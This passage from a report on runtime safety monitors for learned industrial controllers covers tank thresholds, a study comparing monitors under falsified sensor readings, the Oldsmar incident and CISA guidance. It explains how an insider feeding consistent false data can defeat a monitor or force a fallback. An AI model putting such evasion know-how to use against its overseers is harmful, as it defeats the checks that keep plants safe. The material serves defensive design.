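The threshold is well below 2.50 metres because stopping takes time. If the pump runs for two minutes after the command to stop, the level could rise by another 0.10 metres, so the fallback can prevent an overflow only if it starts below 2.40. The level could rise another 0.05 between the monitor's once-a-minute checks, so the monitor has to act at 2.35. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* calls it a common error to assume that the fallback can recover from every safe state. A tank at 2.45 metres is safe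 at that moment but will overflow whatever the monitor does.

Engineers also have to test the rule in bad conditions. If a closed valve stops the town from drawing water, the level rises twice as fast and the threshold must be 2.20.

The switch can be fast enough for moving machines. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, tested a Simplex design on a physical robot that followed a path. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and the design also protected a controller trained by imitation. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The test supports the design's speed more strongly than its security, because injected faults are easier to handle than readings an insider chooses to fool the monitor.

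### A monitor that reads the same false data

An insider can defeat the tank's rule by reporting a level of 2.00 metres every minute, which keeps the monitor at step 2 while the water rises. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore requires a safety case for a fallback to examine shared sensors, along with shared power, processors and communications.

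*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* tested what a monitor can do in this position, using a simulated ring of six mobile phone cells with eight measurement channels. An outsider couldn't forge two of the channels. The attacker falsified two of the others and influenced the learned controller. The readings were then consistent with both a safe state and a dangerous one, and no calculation on those channels could determine which was real. The table compares five monitors under this attack. A load of 1 marks the edge of the safe range.

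| How the monitor decides | Highest load | Fallback took over |
|---|---|---|
| Believes one explanation, which the attacker can choose | 52.9 | Never |
| Finds the best overall fit to all readings | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Switches whenever the explanations disagree | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Switches if any possible explanation is near the limit | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| Does the same with an out-of-date estimate | 18.5 | Step 18, too late |

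The monitor that accounts for every explanation of the readings is the best compromise, because it can't miss a danger consistent with them and it interrupts the learned controller later than the more sensitive monitor. The best-fit monitor, which the study describes as current practice, also kept the load within the safe range, but by a smaller margin. The study tested one attack on one simplified network without measurement noise, so the ranking is more informative than the exact numbers.

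The attacker also needed an accurate model of the plant. With errors of 1 per cent in that model, the falsification showed up on other channels in 92 per cent of trials, and halving the error reduced this to 76 per cent. An attacker with only a vague knowledge of the plant would therefore often be detectable, but a long-serving engineer might know it well enough to avoid this.

Even the best monitor lets an attacker force the fallback to take over whenever they like. This does little harm if the fallback works nearly as well as the controller. At the Cologne junction, however, falling back on the fixed timetable would cause longer waits than the false queues do, so an attacker who wanted delay would have a reason to trigger it.

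Trusted sensors can show which explanation is true. In the simulation, the monitor could tolerate only one corrupt channel when two channels were trusted, but with three trusted channels it could tolerate false readings on all six of the others at once. Operators have to calculate this tolerance carefully, because a model fitted to 400 samples suggested that the original network could tolerate three corrupt channels when it could tolerate only one.

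A fallback also needs enough power to deal with the danger. In a separate test, the attacker's phones created real extra traffic, so every reading was true. The fallback kept the network safe with two extra sessions per period but not with five. With five, the monitor switched to the fallback correctly, but the fallback couldn't shed enough load.

Another approach is to choose a single action that is acceptable in every state the plant might be in. *GUARDIAN* (2026) uses neural network verification tools to calculate every true state possible under an attack of a given strength, then picks the action that is safest across that set. This requires knowing the attack's strength in advance, which is the same difficulty that a perturbation budget creates for hardening.

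A controller can seldom ignore its sensors altogether for long. In Andersson and Dán's pole-balancing tests, the method that ignored them failed in the longer attacks, even though the researchers signaled when each attack had ended.

### Oldsmar and the value of an independent view

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the cursor move on his screen. According to Idaho National Laboratory, someone with remote access raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that controls acidity, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator put it back at once, before the plant's software detected the change. Officials estimated the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the 15,000 customers. The city manager told KPBS (2021) that the system also had acidity alarms throughout.

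The sheriff presented this as an attack, as did the laboratory's report of December 2022. Later accounts cast doubt on whether there was an intruder. *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that the FBI told CyberScoop it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. By then the former city manager was calling the affair a "non-event" and thought the employee credited with catching the change had probably caused it. WaterISAC, the water industry's security information centre, had suggested early on that someone might have meant to enter 110 or 111 and failed to delete two zeros. Control Global states as fact that it was an operator's mistake, which goes further than the FBI did.

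Who was right makes little difference to the design of limits, because a simple range check would have blocked the value whether it came from sabotage or a typing error. Control Global says the value was far beyond what the equipment could deliver and that a properly designed system would have refused it. The delay in the pipes and the acidity alarms also gave the plant more chances to catch the change.

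Range checks can miss harmful changes within the normal range. Idaho National Laboratory notes that the plant needed a wide range of settings because its groundwater varied. An insider who raised the dose to the top of that range would pass the check, and staff might then have to rely on the acidity alarms. The Oldsmar incident also involved a changed setting rather than false readings, and the plant's operator could see the change on the screen. If someone had falsified the acidity readings instead, the screen might have looked normal while the dose rose.

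Operators therefore need information that doesn't come through the controller's data pipeline. The December 2025 principles from CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. At the toy tank, an operator could look through the hatch once a shift.

Operators also need to be able to run the plant manually. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026). CISA warns that reliance on AI can make this worse, because staff lose the skills they would need when it fails. A manual fallback may not work if nobody has practised it.

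### Official guidance

The CISA principles are the most direct official advice on learned controllers. They tell operators to:

- provide a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control;
- set thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI system;
- log its inputs and outputs under an identity separate from any person's or machine's;
- send data out of the control network to the AI system, without giving it a permanent route back in;
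- limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop.

The principles are voluntary, and each operator has to choose its own thresholds. The last item is hard to reconcile with the controllers in this literature, which act every few seconds or minutes. A person can't approve every insulin dose or traffic light change, so in practice people have to supervise the controller's limits instead of its individual actions.

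The US standards institute NIST has published a general vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The OECD's catalogue entry on this taxonomy, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), describes it as covering the stages of attack, the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and methods of mitigation. Because the taxonomy lists capabilities separately from knowledge, an operator can use it to record that a shift worker can write to a sensor without knowing the network, or the reverse. The operator needs other grounds for deciding whether to restrict capabilities or knowledge first.

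CISA's April 2026 zero trust guidance has more detail on accounts, keys and logs, but covers control systems in general. It lists insiders among the threats operators should consider. The guidance partly answers an earlier complaint by Control Global that official water security guidance was not designed for control systems.

US government auditors found that federal agencies had not taken required steps to secure their own control systems, according to *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026). The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, has asked CISA for a binding directive. Its November report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, argues that the ability to keep operating through an attack should become a central aim of US policy on AI security.

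### Old equipment, delay and cost

Control equipment can stay in service for decades, and much of it can't cryptographically sign the data it sends. CISA suggests putting a gateway in front of such devices to add authentication and encryption. The link between the sensor and the gateway is still unprotected, which may be acceptable if the attacker is remote, but not if the attacker is a technician with a key to the cabinet. An ordinary network scan for weaknesses can also knock an old device offline.

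The delay from checking signatures matters most where control cycles are short. A ten-millisecond check would be negligible for a tank controller that acts once a minute or a junction controller that acts every ten seconds. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* deals with mobile phone networks, where a control cycle lasts between ten milliseconds and one second, so the same check could take up an entire cycle.

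Separating duties is hardest for small operators. Control Global reports more than 130 control system incidents at water utilities, most of them at small ones. A utility with two technicians can't give every redundant sensor its own administrator and still cover holidays.

Some organizations put more effort into watching their staff for signs of trouble. Whether this works depends heavily on false alarms. Imagine a company with 2,000 employees, one of whom is a saboteur, and a monitoring programme that would flag 80 per cent of saboteurs and 1 per cent of honest staff. It flags about 20 honest people, and the chance that any one flagged person is the saboteur is

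$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 20} \approx 4\% .$$

A high detection rate alone therefore doesn't show that such a programme is useful. The company can limit access and restrict the pump without guessing who the saboteur is.

These safeguards need someone to manage them, and that person is an insider too. The administrator of the password vault can open it, and the engineer who sets the pump's cap can raise it. Plants also need emergency accounts that bypass the normal controls, because an operator who is locked out can't stop a flood. CISA recommends making these accounts expire quickly and auditing their use closely. The auditor should be someone who can't use the accounts. A small utility might have to ask a neighbouring one to do the audits and keep copies of its logs, which would show the neighbour's staff in detail how its plant works.
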